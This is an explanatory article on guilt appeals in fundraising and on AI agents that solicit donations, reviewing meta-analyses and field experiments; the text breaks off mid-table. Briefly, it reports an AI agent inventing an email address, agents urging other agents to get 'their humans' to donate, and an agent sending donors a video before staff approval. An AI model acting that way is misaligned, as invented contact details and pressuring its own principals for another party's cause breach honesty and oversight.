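# Ethics of guilt appeals by AI agents advocating for causes

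## What is a guilt appeal, and what changes when an AI agent makes it?

A guilt appeal is a message meant to make someone feel guilty, or expect to feel guilty, so that they will act. Charities use guilt appeals to raise money, health campaigns use them to change habits, and companies have used them to sell oatmeal and dental floss. Until recently, people wrote all of these messages. Now AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, also find possible donors, write to them and ask for gifts. Universities use most of the known ones, and one group of agents has raised money in a public experiment. The ethical question is when such an agent may try to make a person feel guilty, and when the attempt becomes manipulation, which is roughly influence that works through a fault in someone's thinking, feeling or choosing.

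### Guilt and the feelings near it

Guilt is an unpleasant feeling about one's own conduct. Most philosophers hold that it includes the thought that one has done something morally wrong. Zhao calls this the received account in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* and argues against it. Even on the received account, the thought need not be a belief the person would defend. Zhao imagines someone who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish household, later gave up its dietary rules, and still feels a lingering guilt when ordering a Cuban sandwich. A charity appeal could similarly make a donor feel guilty even if the donor would reject the accusation after a minute's thought.

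People can feel guilty without having done wrong, so philosophers ask whether an emotion is fitting, meaning that it matches the facts. Fear of a rattlesnake is fitting because the snake can kill you, but fear of a toy snake is not. Guilt is fitting when the person has failed, or would fail, in a real duty. Zhao adds that fittingness does not settle whether the feeling would be prudent or morally appropriate. It can also be cruel to accuse someone of a wrong they did commit.

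People most often confuse guilt with shame. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, tie shame to a perceived lack of power to live up to one's ideal self, and guilt to a perceived power and willingness to do harm. Guilt therefore tends to lead people to make repairs or punish themselves, while shame tends to make them withdraw or try harder to become the person they want to be. *When style meets strategy* (2026) repeats the familiar shorthand that guilt means "I did something bad" and shame means "I am a bad person", but notes that recent work treats the two as overlapping. Someone writing a letter about a famine appeals to guilt by mentioning that the reader didn't answer the last letter, and to shame by calling the reader selfish. According to Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*,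 shame is a poor way to persuade people in most contexts.

People can feel pity or empathy without thinking about their own conduct. *What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) describes empathy as feeling *with* another person and sympathy as feeling *for* them. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* describes pity as a reduced form of sympathy that has acquired a negative connotation. A photograph of a hungry child can stir any of these feelings in someone who has never considered whether they owe the child anything. Guilt arises when donors think about their own conduct or comfort. Real appeals mix these feelings, so a charity that tries to arouse pity may also arouse guilt.

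### Three kinds of guilt

Advertisers have worked with guilt long enough for researchers to sort their methods. Huhmann and Brotherton (1997), in *A content analysis of guilt appeals in popular magazine advertisements*, went through 2,769 advertisements from 24 American magazines of 1992 and 1993 and found guilt appeals in 153 of them. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Guilt over a past act**, which they call reactive guilt. An advertisement might remind a husband that he once forgot his wedding anniversary and that his wife cried.
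- **Anticipated guilt**, which a person expects to feel later if they refuse. Investment firms have used it on new parents by picturing a child with no money for college.
- **Existential guilt**, which is guilt about being better off than others, without having wronged them.

Anticipated guilt accounted for 61.9 percent of the guilt appeals counted, guilt over a past act for 29.4 percent and existential guilt for 8.7 percent. Most of the existential appeals came from charities and public service campaigns, so the rarest kind in advertising overall is the one that matters most for fundraising.

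Existential guilt also fits the received account worst, since a comfortable reader did not cause the famine. In *When guilt works*, a review of guilt-appeal experiments, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe people who feel guilty after surviving a disaster, a round of layoffs or cancer, and attribute this guilt to a sense of having failed in one's duties to society. Zhao takes guilt at undeservedly doing better than others as evidence that guilt requires no thought of wrongdoing, only a sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad. Reis-Dennis, in *Guilt*, argues that wrongdoing is central. In his view, guilty people think that by doing wrong they have incurred a debt, which they must repay or seek forgiveness for, so survivors may feel awful but have no penance to perform.

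If well-off people have a duty to give to charity, someone who refuses may be failing in that duty, and the guilt an appeal provokes may be warranted. If they have no such duty, the appeal makes them feel they owe something they don't. Even someone who accepts the duty has to say how much it requires, and whether it requires a gift to this particular cause today.

### The two parts of an appeal

A guilt appeal tells donors that they fall short and offers an act that would make up for it. Peng and colleagues call these parts guilt induction and coping. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* (Graton and Mailliez, 2019) describes the same sequence and opens with a charity advertisement that follows it. An African woman lies in a desert holding a stylish handbag, and the slogan reads "Handbag: 32€. Food for a week: 4€". The advertisement uses the handbag's price to accuse the viewer and the food's price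 to offer a way to make amends.

For a guilt appeal to work, the donor has to reach certain conclusions about the suffering it shows. Peng and colleagues list three: that the donor bears some responsibility for the cause, that the donor can control the cause, and that the cause can change. Existential appeals can work without the first. The donor also has to be able to do what the appeal asks. Scientific American gives the example of parents whose smoking puts their children at risk of asthma: telling them to "just quit" may ask too much, but they can start smoking outside tonight. Donating is an unusually easy way to make amends, which helps explain why charities like guilt appeals even though their average effect on people is small.

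The table below sets out an invented appeal in two versions. Each column, read from top to bottom, is a complete message.

| Part | Neutral version | Guilt version |
|---|---|---|
| The need | The river clinic treats 200 children a week for malaria. | The river clinic treats 200 children a week for malaria. |
| Claim about a past act | | You opened our last message about them and gave nothing. |
| Claim about being better off | | Your own children have never had to wait for medicine. |
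| Claim about later guilt | | If you close this message too, you will know that a child went without. |
| The act | Ten dollars pays for one child's treatment. You can give here. | Ten dollars pays for one child's treatment. Give now and put this right. |

The need and the price are the same in both columns. The guilt version adds three claims that the donor falls short, one for each kind of guilt, and presents the gift as a way to make up for it. Each claim would need different evidence. The charity's records can show whether the donor opened the last message. The line about a child going without is a prediction about what happens if this donor doesn't give, and it is false if other gifts cover the cost.

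The neutral version may still make some readers feel guilty. Huhmann and Brotherton treat a plain statement of fact, such as "Last night, two million children in the U.S. went to bed hungry," as one way to arouse guilt. It was the most common type in their sample, at 48.2 percent of guilt statements. A message is a guilt appeal when it is meant to produce guilt. Whether an AI agent can mean to do something in the full human sense is a hard question. A workable test that avoids it is whether the agent, or whoever instructed it, chose the wording because of the guilt it would produce.

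An AI agent may be able to use accusations that magazines rarely print. Huhmann and Brotherton wrote an accusing form of their example, "Last night, you let a child go to bed hungry again", but found that such statements made up only 5 percent of the total in the same magazine sample. None of the existential appeals relied on them. In face-to-face conversation, by contrast, accusations are the most common way to make someone feel guilty. The two researchers suspected that a magazine is too distant from its reader for such lines. An AI agent that writes to one person, looks up that person's past gifts and answers their replies is much closer to conversation than to print.

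### Four parties, and who decides

An appeal of this sort involves four parties. The *agent* makes the request, and the *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The *donor* is the person who receives the request, whether or not they give, and the *beneficiary* is the person or animal the cause is meant to help. One person can have two of these roles, as when someone uses an agent to raise money for their own surgery. The parties' interests can also diverge. A harsh message may bring the principal money this week but leave the donor unwilling to open anything about that cause again, which would hurt the beneficiary.

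Many charities use AI without using an agent. A fundraiser asks a chatbot for a draft, edits it, and decides who gets it and when. The fundraiser sees any accusing sentence before the donor does, and can remove it. Blackbaud, a large seller of software to charities, reserves the word "agentic" for AI designed to "pursue goals and complete tasks autonomously" (*What Is Agentic AI and Why It Matters for Social Impact*). Such an agent chooses whom to ask, when and how, and may send the message without anyone reading it first. Its choice of recipient becomes part of the appeal, because a line that only annoys one person may deeply distress another. An agent that keeps doing whatever raised money could also end up targeting the people who give in to guilt most easily, even if nobody told it to look for them.

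### The AI Village fundraisers

The best-documented case of AI agents asking the public for money is the AI Village, a project of AI Digest. It gives several AI models a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and lets anyone watch. In 2025 the goal was to raise money for a charity of the agents' choice. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,984, of which $1,481 was for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

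Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Without needing to be told that thank-you emails are known to bring in further gifts, it decided to send them to donors for that reason. It then made up an email address to send one to.

The 2026 campaign, for Doctors Without Borders, used more capable models than the 2025 campaign but raised far less. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) puts the final total at $510. AI Digest gives the same total, from 17 donors, in a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. The campaign's main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 from 16 supporters against a goal of $5,000. The other $5 probably came through the charity's own page, which the agents also advertised. For weeks the agents believed they were beating the 2025 total,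 because they had mistaken the $232 on one agent's page for the whole amount raised that year.

Tekofsky blames the drop mainly on a smaller human audience. In 2025, spectators could talk to the agents in the chat, and those spectators gave most of the money. By 2026 the chat was closed to them and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Some donors were plainly giving to the agents as much as to the patients. One wrote "You guys are precious!!" on *AI Village Turns 1*. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the appeals were.

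The main donation page reads much like the neutral column above, with facts about the charity and a range of sums. The agent gemini-3-1-pro, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote in a more pressing style on the programmers' site DEV Community. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, it set a deadline of two o'clock that afternoon and told humans to "Be Donor #7!" and agents to "Tell your human to donate!" In *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, it repeated the deadline and urged fellow agents to keep telling their humans.

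A later post from the same account, gemini-3-1-pro's *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, has a very different tone. It closes with a poem by the agents that includes the line "Let the choice be yours, quiet and deliberate." The poem also includes the words "No scoreboard", although the post is about beating a record.

None of these posts is a guilt appeal. The urgent ones press readers with a deadline and a running count, but they don't claim that a reader who gives nothing has fallen short. The posts also raise a separate problem, because an AI assistant that tells "its human" to donate is asking for money from the person it works for, at the request of somebody else's agent.

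The closest the campaign came to a guilt appeal was a pitch Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted on a message board for agents, which Tekofsky quotes: "If you ever want to put a human life ahead of the pronoun debate". The line implies that the reader has fallen short by putting a quarrel ahead of people's lives, and that donating would make up for it. On a forum for human readers, the same model was much tamer. It introduced itself as an AI agent and gave reasons for choosing the charity.

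People had some control over what the agents sent. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, Gemini 3.1 Pro describes a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans without prior approval. The rule limits whom an agent may approach, but doesn't address what the agent may try to make them feel.

### Commercial autonomous fundraisers

Companies now sell agents that do this work. In 2024, the start-up Givzey began testing an "autonomous fundraiser", a computer-generated avatar that texts and emails donors. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024), Givzey's chief executive, Adam Martel, says a summer trial with 119 donors to two universities brought in 13 gifts worth $3,400. Donors had to opt in, the institutions told them that the fundraiser was not a real person, and staff reviewed the messages. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the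 data firm DonorSearch, worried in the same article that a very persuasive bot "wouldn't know the difference between asking someone for money and manipulating someone to give".

A year later the product, which Givzey now called a "virtual engagement officer", was much more widely used and had more autonomy. Givzey told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025 (*Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?*, 2025). That averages $40,000 each, but Martel credits Bucknell University alone with more than $250,000, which he attributes to the quality of the donors Bucknell assigned to the avatar. William & Mary began with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much, and its vice president for advancement thinks this limited its results. The $2 million therefore reflects whom the avatar wrote to as well as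 how well it asked, and without a matched group of donors who never heard from it, nobody can tell how much of the money would have come in anyway. Martel also reports that only 0.1 percent of donors opted out.

The Chronicle describes gentle messages that show no sign of a guilt appeal: birthday greetings, invitations and news of the university. But the institutions have handed over much of their control over what is sent. Susan Lewers, who runs major gifts at the Illinois Institute of Technology, does not approve messages in advance from Scarlet, the institute's avatar. At the end of one year, Scarlet made a video and texted it to everyone in its portfolio before Lewers had seen it. Lewers had "a moment of panic", watched it and was delighted. Scarlet can use only approved material, which limits its factual errors about the institute but does much less to limit its tone with donors.

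Blackbaud has brought the same idea to a far bigger market. Blackbaud (2026) announced on 17 March that its Development Agent was available to American users of Raiser's Edge NXT, its fundraising software, and said the agent could do "fully autonomous" work under human supervision. In *AI won't fix fundraising*, the fundraiser Mark Phillips, a critic of the product, draws on press reports of a talk that Blackbaud's chief executive gave to investors. According to these reports, the agent uses wealth data to profile possible donors, writes to them by text, email or avatar, and either passes a large prospect to a human colleague or closes the gift itself. The reported price is a flat $25,000 to $30,000 a year. The example given to investors was a university with 190,000 alumni, only a fraction of whom its staff can reach. At that price the agent can write to the rest for very little extra, and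 a human supervisor could read only a small share of what it sends.

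## Do guilt appeals work, and why do they backfire?

On average, guilt appeals persuade people slightly better than neutral messages do, but some do worse, and strong ones tend to make people angry. Researchers argued for years about whether guilt appeals work. Antonetti and Baines (2015), in *Guilt in Marketing Research*, reviewed 109 publications and described their effectiveness as contested. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a clearer picture, although at first they seem to contradict each other.

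### The average effect

Peng and colleagues pooled 127 results from 26 experiments with 7,512 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a guilt appeal with a control group. The average effect was g = 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). The statistic g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples.

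An effect of 0.19 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the guilt appeal would have the higher score about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. (For scores that follow a bell curve, the chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

Suppose that 10 percent of donors give after a neutral message, and that the whole effect carries over to giving. A standard conversion multiplies g by π/√3, about 1.81, to get the change in the log odds. Here that change is 0.34, which multiplies the odds of giving by about 1.41. The odds rise from 0.111 to 0.157, so the share who give rises to about 13.5 percent, or to 11.8 and 15.6 percent at the two ends of the confidence interval. In a mailing to 1,000 people, the guilt appeal would bring in about 35 extra gifts. It would also reach 865 people who give nothing, and any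 guilt it caused them would not help the beneficiary.

Assuming that the effect carries over to giving is generous, because only 14 of the 127 results measured behaviour. Their average effect was 0.16, which would raise giving in the example to about 13 percent. Even that figure is not an estimate for charities, because the behaviour results are not limited to donations and nearly half of all the results came from experiments on environmental topics. The average effect was larger for the 31 results that measured what people intended to do, at 0.29, and largest for how guilty people felt, at 0.46.

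The effects also varied widely. Peng and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.24, a standard deviation of 0.49, which is more than twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third are below zero. Some of the variation arises because the review pools different outcomes, such as feelings, opinions and actions, but a charity still can't assume its own appeal will have the average effect.

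Even 0.19 may be a little high. The published studies averaged 0.22 and the four unpublished ones only 0.01, although the standard tests found no publication bias. The effect also seems to fade, averaging 0.21 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.13 when they waited up to a week. The one study that waited longer found no effect, but it supplied only two results.

### Why blame does not help

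Peng and colleagues compared experiments whose appeals had a certain feature with experiments whose appeals lacked it:

| Feature of the appeal | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the audience responsible for the suffering | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Presents the cause as something that can change | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Presents the cause as under the audience's control | 0.18 | 0.22 |
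| Recommends a way to make amends | 0.22 | −0.20 |

In the first row, appeals that only described the suffering did much better than appeals that told people they were to blame. This is surprising, because blame ought to make people feel guiltier and so persuade them better. In the invented appeal for the river clinic, the line "If you close this message too, you will know that a child went without" comes close to blaming the reader.

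Peng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which concerns existential guilt, is that people may accept an obligation to help more readily if they reach that conclusion themselves. The second is that people dispute blame. They may admit that they did something but justify it, or deny that it was so bad. Unlike a description of a sick child, an accusation gives them something specific to argue with.

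In Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, Peng advises persuaders to leave the responsibility implicit and warns that guilt "will not generate some magic outcome". The article also reports that guilt worked better when it was "existential". That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the study compared appeals that blamed people with appeals that didn't, and existential guilt is one explanation of the difference. Blame weakened the appeals, but on average they still did slightly better than the control messages.

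The comparisons in the table are also limited because the experiments weren't randomly assigned to use or avoid blame, so those that used it may have differed in topic, audience or quality. When Peng and colleagues put all the features into one statistical model, the disadvantage of blame became only marginally significant, and the advantages of a changeable cause and a recommended remedy were no longer statistically clear. The figure for appeals without a remedy comes from only eight results in three studies.

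Closeness to the victim made less difference than Peng and colleagues had expected, given that transgressors usually feel guiltier when they have hurt a friend or relative. Appeals about someone in a personal relationship with the audience averaged 0.20, appeals about strangers 0.15, and appeals about animals, nature or other subjects 0.27. The small gap between the first two is good for charities, because most of them ask people to help strangers.

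### More guilt does not mean more persuasion

In *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), Turner and Rains tested whether appeals that make people feel guiltier are also more persuasive. More intense appeals raised more guilt (r = .29 across 24 comparisons) and more anger (r = .24 across the eight comparisons that measured it). But the amount of guilt an appeal raised did not predict its effect on attitudes or intentions. Turner and Rains found neither a straight-line relationship nor a curved one in which moderate guilt would work best.

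This is compatible with a small positive average effect. According to Peng and colleagues, Turner and Rains also found that guilt appeals have a small effect on attitudes and intentions. Three appeals might raise different amounts of guilt but each increase people's intention to give by the same small amount. A review comparing these appeals with neutral messages would find that they work, even though comparing them with each other would show no benefit from more guilt. Peng and colleagues made the first comparison and left out studies that only compared different levels of guilt.

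Extra guilt may add nothing because something else in the appeals persuades people, such as the facts about the need or the sympathy they arouse, or because anger cancels out the benefit of the guilt. Turner and Rains tested the second explanation by allowing for anger, and the result did not change, but they had only eight comparisons. Even 26 comparisons may be too few to detect a modest relationship. Their result gives fundraisers no reason to make guilt appeals more intense, though it doesn't prove that guilt is useless. Peng and colleagues describe an older analysis of five studies, in which Daniel O'Keefe found that more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive (r = −.26).

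Xu and Guo (2018) report a far larger effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions*. They pooled eight studies with 2,061 people and found r = .49, or about 1.1 on the scale Peng and colleagues use, nearly six times their average. An effect that large would raise giving from 10 percent to 46 percent in the fundraising example.

Several differences help explain the gap, and neither number is a good guide to what a charity should expect. Xu and Guo counted only attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour. Their eight studies also varied widely, and the confidence interval runs from .31 to .64. Peng and colleagues add that some of those studies tested messages meant to change something other than guilt, such as people's sense of what is normal. Their own figure for health appeals was −0.01, but it comes from only four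 results and includes outcomes such as how threatened people felt.

### Anger and the freedom to refuse

Some of the earliest evidence that strong guilt appeals cause anger comes from commercial advertising. Coulter and Pinto (1995), in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, showed sixty working mothers advertisements with different levels of guilt. The moderate appeals made the mothers feel guiltiest. As the appeals grew stronger, the mothers thought worse of the advertisements and the companies behind them. Anger helped explain this, and it also affected whether the mothers intended to buy.

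The finding that guilt peaks at the middle level is shaky, partly because sixty people are not many for a comparison of three levels. In *Note on guilt appeals in advertising* (1992), a similar study of 57 working mothers, the medium and high levels both produced more guilt than the low one. The link between intensity and anger has better support because Turner and Rains found it again in later experiments.

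Something similar happens when companies advertise their support for a cause. Singh, Crisafulli and Quamina found that guilt appeals reduced viewers' negative inferences when the advertisement was low in emotional intensity, according to the Advertising Research Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Guilt* (2019) covers what is probably the same study, in which 250 British consumers watched one-minute videos about child hunger and childhood cancer. Its headline describes donors as wary of high-emotion appeals.

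Reactance, a term that goes back to Jack Brehm's work in 1966, is the anger and resistance people show when they feel a threat to their freedom to choose. Guilt appeals are especially likely to provoke it because they attach a moral penalty to one of the options. A donor can still refuse the river clinic's appeal, but refusing can seem to mean accepting an ugly description of that choice. Getting angry at the clinic lets the donor reject both the appeal and the description.

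Appeals that offered a way to make amends did better in the meta-analysis, but reactance makes that offer harder to get right. Peng and colleagues also describe experiments by Graton and Ric in which guilty participants paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends, and liked them more, while an explicit demand such as a request for a donation could make people feel coerced. Guilty people may want to make amends but also want the decision to be theirs. If so, "You can give here" should work better than "Give now and put this right", although nobody has compared the two.

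Inside Retail's *Checkout charity* reports that the discomfort of being asked for a donation at the till made shoppers doubt the company's motives. Many suspected that it wanted to improve its image, and some wrongly believed that it got a tax benefit from their gifts. The article suggests telling customers about the request earlier, on posters or flyers, which would give them time to decide before a cashier is waiting for an answer.

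### Suspicion

People also resist a message when they believe it uses unfair means to influence them, a belief called perceived manipulative intent. *Enhancing or disrupting guilt* (Cotte, Coulter and Moore, 2005) examined this belief and the advertisement's credibility as judgements that can strengthen or disrupt the guilt an advertiser hopes to cause.

Hibbert, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Guilt appeals*, studied the same problem in charity advertising. They surveyed people's reactions to an advertisement rather than running a randomised experiment, and the sample consisted of people who had given to charity before, according to the International Centre for Behavioural Business Research's *Guilt Appeal and Charitable Giving*. The survey drew on persuasion knowledge, meaning what people know about the tactics advertisers use on them. Someone who recognises a photograph of a sad child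 as a technique can use that knowledge to resist feeling guilty.

The results mostly fit this idea. People who felt guiltier were more willing to give. Those who saw the advertisement as manipulative or distrusted advertising in general felt less guilty, while those who thought well of the charity felt guiltier.

Unexpectedly, perceived manipulative intent also had a direct *positive* link with the intention to give, separate from its link with guilt. People who already mean to give may study an appeal more closely, notice the technique and not mind it, and a survey can't rule that out. Because the two links work in opposite directions, suspicion may reduce guilt without reducing the number of people who intend to give.

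*An exploratory study of existential guilt appeals in charitable advertisements* used a television advertisement and found that perceived manipulative intent did not alter the relationship between existential guilt and the intention to donate. This doesn't contradict Hibbert and colleagues, because suspicion of manipulation may stop some people from feeling guilty without changing how guilt affects the rest. Both studies measured intentions, so neither shows that suspicious people gave less money.

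People can only resent a guilt tactic they have noticed. If suspicion reduces guilt, a hidden tactic may work better than an obvious one. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a charity's appeals are fair.

### Whether people can help

Guilt appeals also work better when donors believe they can give the help needed, a belief researchers call efficacy. A psychology textbook from OpenTextBC makes this point, citing a 2008 study by Basil, Ridgway and Basil. Peng and colleagues note that people who feel guilty but can't repair the harm may deal with the feeling by avoiding or rejecting the message. That may be why the few appeals that offered no remedy did worse than no guilt appeal at all.

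The same textbook describes an experiment in which students who had accidentally harmed one person became more likely to help someone else unconnected with the harm. Meta-analyses of experiments find correlations of .26 and .28 between having just done something wrong and later compliance. None of these experiments tested guilt appeals, and Peng and colleagues caution that something other than guilt may drive the compliance. But the results suggest that a charity could benefit from guilt unrelated to its cause.

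Fundraisers could also evoke such guilt deliberately. In the meta-analysis, asking people to recall or imagine a situation that would make them feel guilty had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for persuasive messages. An agent that holds a conversation can ask someone for a painful memory and then respond to it, which a leaflet can hardly do. The person's guilt might be entirely appropriate to the remembered act and still give them no reason to support the charity.

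### When real money is at stake

Few experiments measure actual gifts. Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues, in *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?* (2026), ran one with 301 students at a German university. Nearly all the students had earned ten euros for taking part and could give some of it to an environmental charity that plants trees. Before deciding whether to donate, each student watched a randomly assigned four-minute video. The guilt video covered the human causes of climate change and both personal and shared responsibility for it. Other groups saw videos designed to cause hope or anxiety, and the control group saw one about how light reflects off objects.

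Seventy-one percent of the students who watched the guilt video gave something, compared with 60 percent of the control group. A gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = .155). After Bechtoldt and colleagues adjusted for differences such as past giving, the gap was 14 percentage points, still not significant by the usual standard (p = .065). Among the students who gave, the guilt video had no clear effect on the amount. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 18 points, so the video may have had a useful effect or none. The guilt video also contained information about climate change that the control video lacked, and that information alone may have led some students to give.

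Students who donated reported less guilt afterwards than right after the video, while guilt did not fall significantly among those who kept their money. Giving seems to bring relief, as the theory of guilt appeals predicts. However, the students chose whether to give, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A much larger set of real donations points in the opposite direction. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, analysed 1,017 online conversations between two humans, in which one tried to persuade the other to give part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. Petrova and colleagues used three language models to label the persuaders' 10,600 messages with 41 strategies. One line they classed as guilt induction was "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?"

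People gave money in 32.7 percent of the 104 conversations that contained guilt induction and in 56.0 percent of the other 913. The average gift was $0.67 with guilt and $2.34 without it. Guilt was the only strategy with a statistically significant link to less giving, and people's replies to it were much more negative than replies to the average message. Petrova and colleagues see this as consistent with reactance.

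Alternatively, persuaders may turn to guilt when they are already losing, which the timing supports. The donation rate was 45.9 percent when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 34.3 percent when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6 percent when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from the conversations with no guilt. After Petrova and colleagues adjusted for how positive and interested the other person sounded, guilt was still associated with 40 percent lower odds of giving. That adjustment can't fully separate cause from effect, since a person's tone may be a reaction to the guilt or the reason the persuader tried it. The guilt labels are also uncertain, since only 16 conversations received one from all three models.

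The German experiment is better evidence about cause because participants were randomly assigned to see the guilt video. The conversations are closer to what an AI agent does because the persuader could see a refusal coming and respond to it. They suggest that guilt is a poor last resort, since a donor who is already saying no rarely changes their mind after a guilt-inducing message, even if the message did not cause the refusal.

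Older fundraising data give more support to appeals that use unpleasant emotions. Live Science's *The Key to Fundraising* describes a study in which Robert Fisher and colleagues examined which of 4,868 appeals for a public television station brought in money. Appeals to negative emotions and to the benefit for other people did better than appeals to the giver's own benefit. But Live Science credits guilt in its headline and shame in its text, so the result is weak evidence about guilt in particular.

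People may also act on guilt without anyone accusing them. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people behaved more generously when they knew the harm their choices could do to others. The effect appeared to come from guilt rather than worry about what others would think. This fits the finding that appeals work better when they describe suffering without assigning blame.

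An appeal that raises money today can lose a supporter later. In a survey of 1,626 charity supporters, 34 percent had considered stopping their support because of guilt-heavy requests (Lake, 2026, *Pushy, too-frequent asks top reasons supporters consider leaving charities, report finds*). Many of them may never leave, but an experiment that counts gifts on a single day would miss those who do.

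## What does repeated asking cost?

Repeated requests annoy donors, and some respond by avoiding the next request or leaving the mailing list. It is much less certain that they also give less. "Donor fatigue" means a fall in willingness to give, or to be asked, that people blame on repeated requests. The term lumps together annoyance, avoidance, unsubscribing and reduced giving, although a charity can face one without the others. A donor may hate the letters but keep giving, or avoid the collector for a charity they admire.

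### Irritation

The best test of whether irritation reduces giving comes from the Netherlands. For *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?* (2009), van Diepen, Donkers and Franses persuaded five of the country's largest charities to send extra letters to randomly chosen donors during one week in March 2007. The 11,740 people in the experiment already gave to two, three or four of the charities. Some got no extra letters and others got up to four, which could triple the number they normally received in a month.

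Three weeks later the researchers surveyed some of the donors and got 1,002 usable replies. Irritation averaged 5.32 on a seven-point scale, and 81 percent of respondents scored above the midpoint. Each extra letter added only 0.067 points (p = .051), so most of the irritation was there before the extra letters.

The irritated donors kept giving. Each extra point of irritation was associated with 0.54 euros less in gifts over the next four months, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Taken at face value, that difference means one extra letter cost the charities less than four cents through irritation and brought in about 1.80 euros. Irritated people also didn't say they planned to give less.

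An earlier survey of 213 people by the same team, *Irritation Due to Direct Mailings from Charities* (Van Diepen, Donkers and Franses, 2006), found that irritation did reduce annual donations. The later study deserves more weight because it used the charities' records of gifts made after the irritation. But the charities excluded anyone who had asked for fewer letters, so the experiment missed the people most likely to react badly. It also tested only one week of heavy mail, so it can't show the effect of years of it.

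Van Diepen and colleagues suggest that guilt and a sense of social responsibility may outweigh the irritation. Donors can't blame a sick child for how often a charity writes, and if every charity writes too often, they can't switch to one that writes less. If this is right, steady income is poor evidence that donors are content with how a charity treats them.

### Smaller gifts later

Extra letters reduced later giving, though apparently not by irritating people. Across all 11,740 donors, each extra letter cut gifts to the five charities by about 0.72 euros over the four months after the survey. The letter had brought in 1.80 euros, so the net gain was about 1.08 euros before printing and postage. Some of the income from an extra letter was therefore money that donors would have given a little later anyway, which fundraisers call cannibalisation. This lowers the value of each request, but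 giving earlier doesn't necessarily mean a donor is tired of giving.

Another worry is that one charity's appeals take money from other charities. Donkers, van Diepen and Franses (2010) tested this in a field experiment in *Do Charities Get More when They Ask More Often?* They found that soon after a mailing, the only remaining effect is a strong reduction in the sender's own later income, and they conclude that charities have little need to coordinate in order to raise more money. This is evidence against the idea that donors have a fixed amount to give, which every appeal reduces. The evidence is only about money, though, and donors may run out of attention or patience first.

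### Avoiding the request

Some people go out of their way to avoid being asked to give. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston over four days in December. The ringers always rang the bell, and in some periods they also looked at each shopper and said "please give today".

With a ringer at one door, the spoken request raised donations by 69 percent. It also drove away about a third of the people who would otherwise have used that door, or about a quarter when both doors had ringers. Hardly anyone avoided a silent ringer. Since donations rose so much even though people stayed away, most of those who stayed away probably wouldn't have given and were avoiding having to say no.

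Andreoni and colleagues report that they overlooked a third door, through the recycling area, and had to estimate how many people used it from the drop in traffic at the other two. They later counted shoppers with no ringers present, which ruled out busy and quiet hours as the explanation for the drop. In *Fair Weather Avoidance* (2015), Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues repeated the experiment at a store in Alaska. Only 4.5 percent of shoppers avoided the collector, and in very cold weather nobody did. The Alaskan store had no third door, and the charity was less well known. People do seem to avoid being asked, but how often they do depends on how easy it is, and ignoring a text message is easier than walking around a building.

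In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) varied how easily people could avoid the request in a door-to-door fundraising campaign near Chicago. Their collectors approached 7,668 households for a local children's hospital or an out-of-state centre for hurricane research. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed.

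About 41 percent of the unwarned households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by roughly a quarter. The plain flyer didn't change how many households gave, but the one with the box cut the share who gave by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the research centre. Almost all of that drop was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household posted a cheque or gave online, although people who wanted to help but disliked talking to strangers could have done either.

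Both experiments show that many people would sacrifice something to avoid being asked even once, and that some people give because refusing is unpleasant. Each experiment was about a single request, so they aren't strictly evidence of fatigue.

### Leaving the list

People can refuse an emailed request, and by unsubscribing they can refuse all future ones too. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment in which DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, emailed 17,391 past donors. A random half also got a reminder a week later if they had neither given nor unsubscribed.

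| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gave | 0.35% (30 people) | 0.53% (46 people) |
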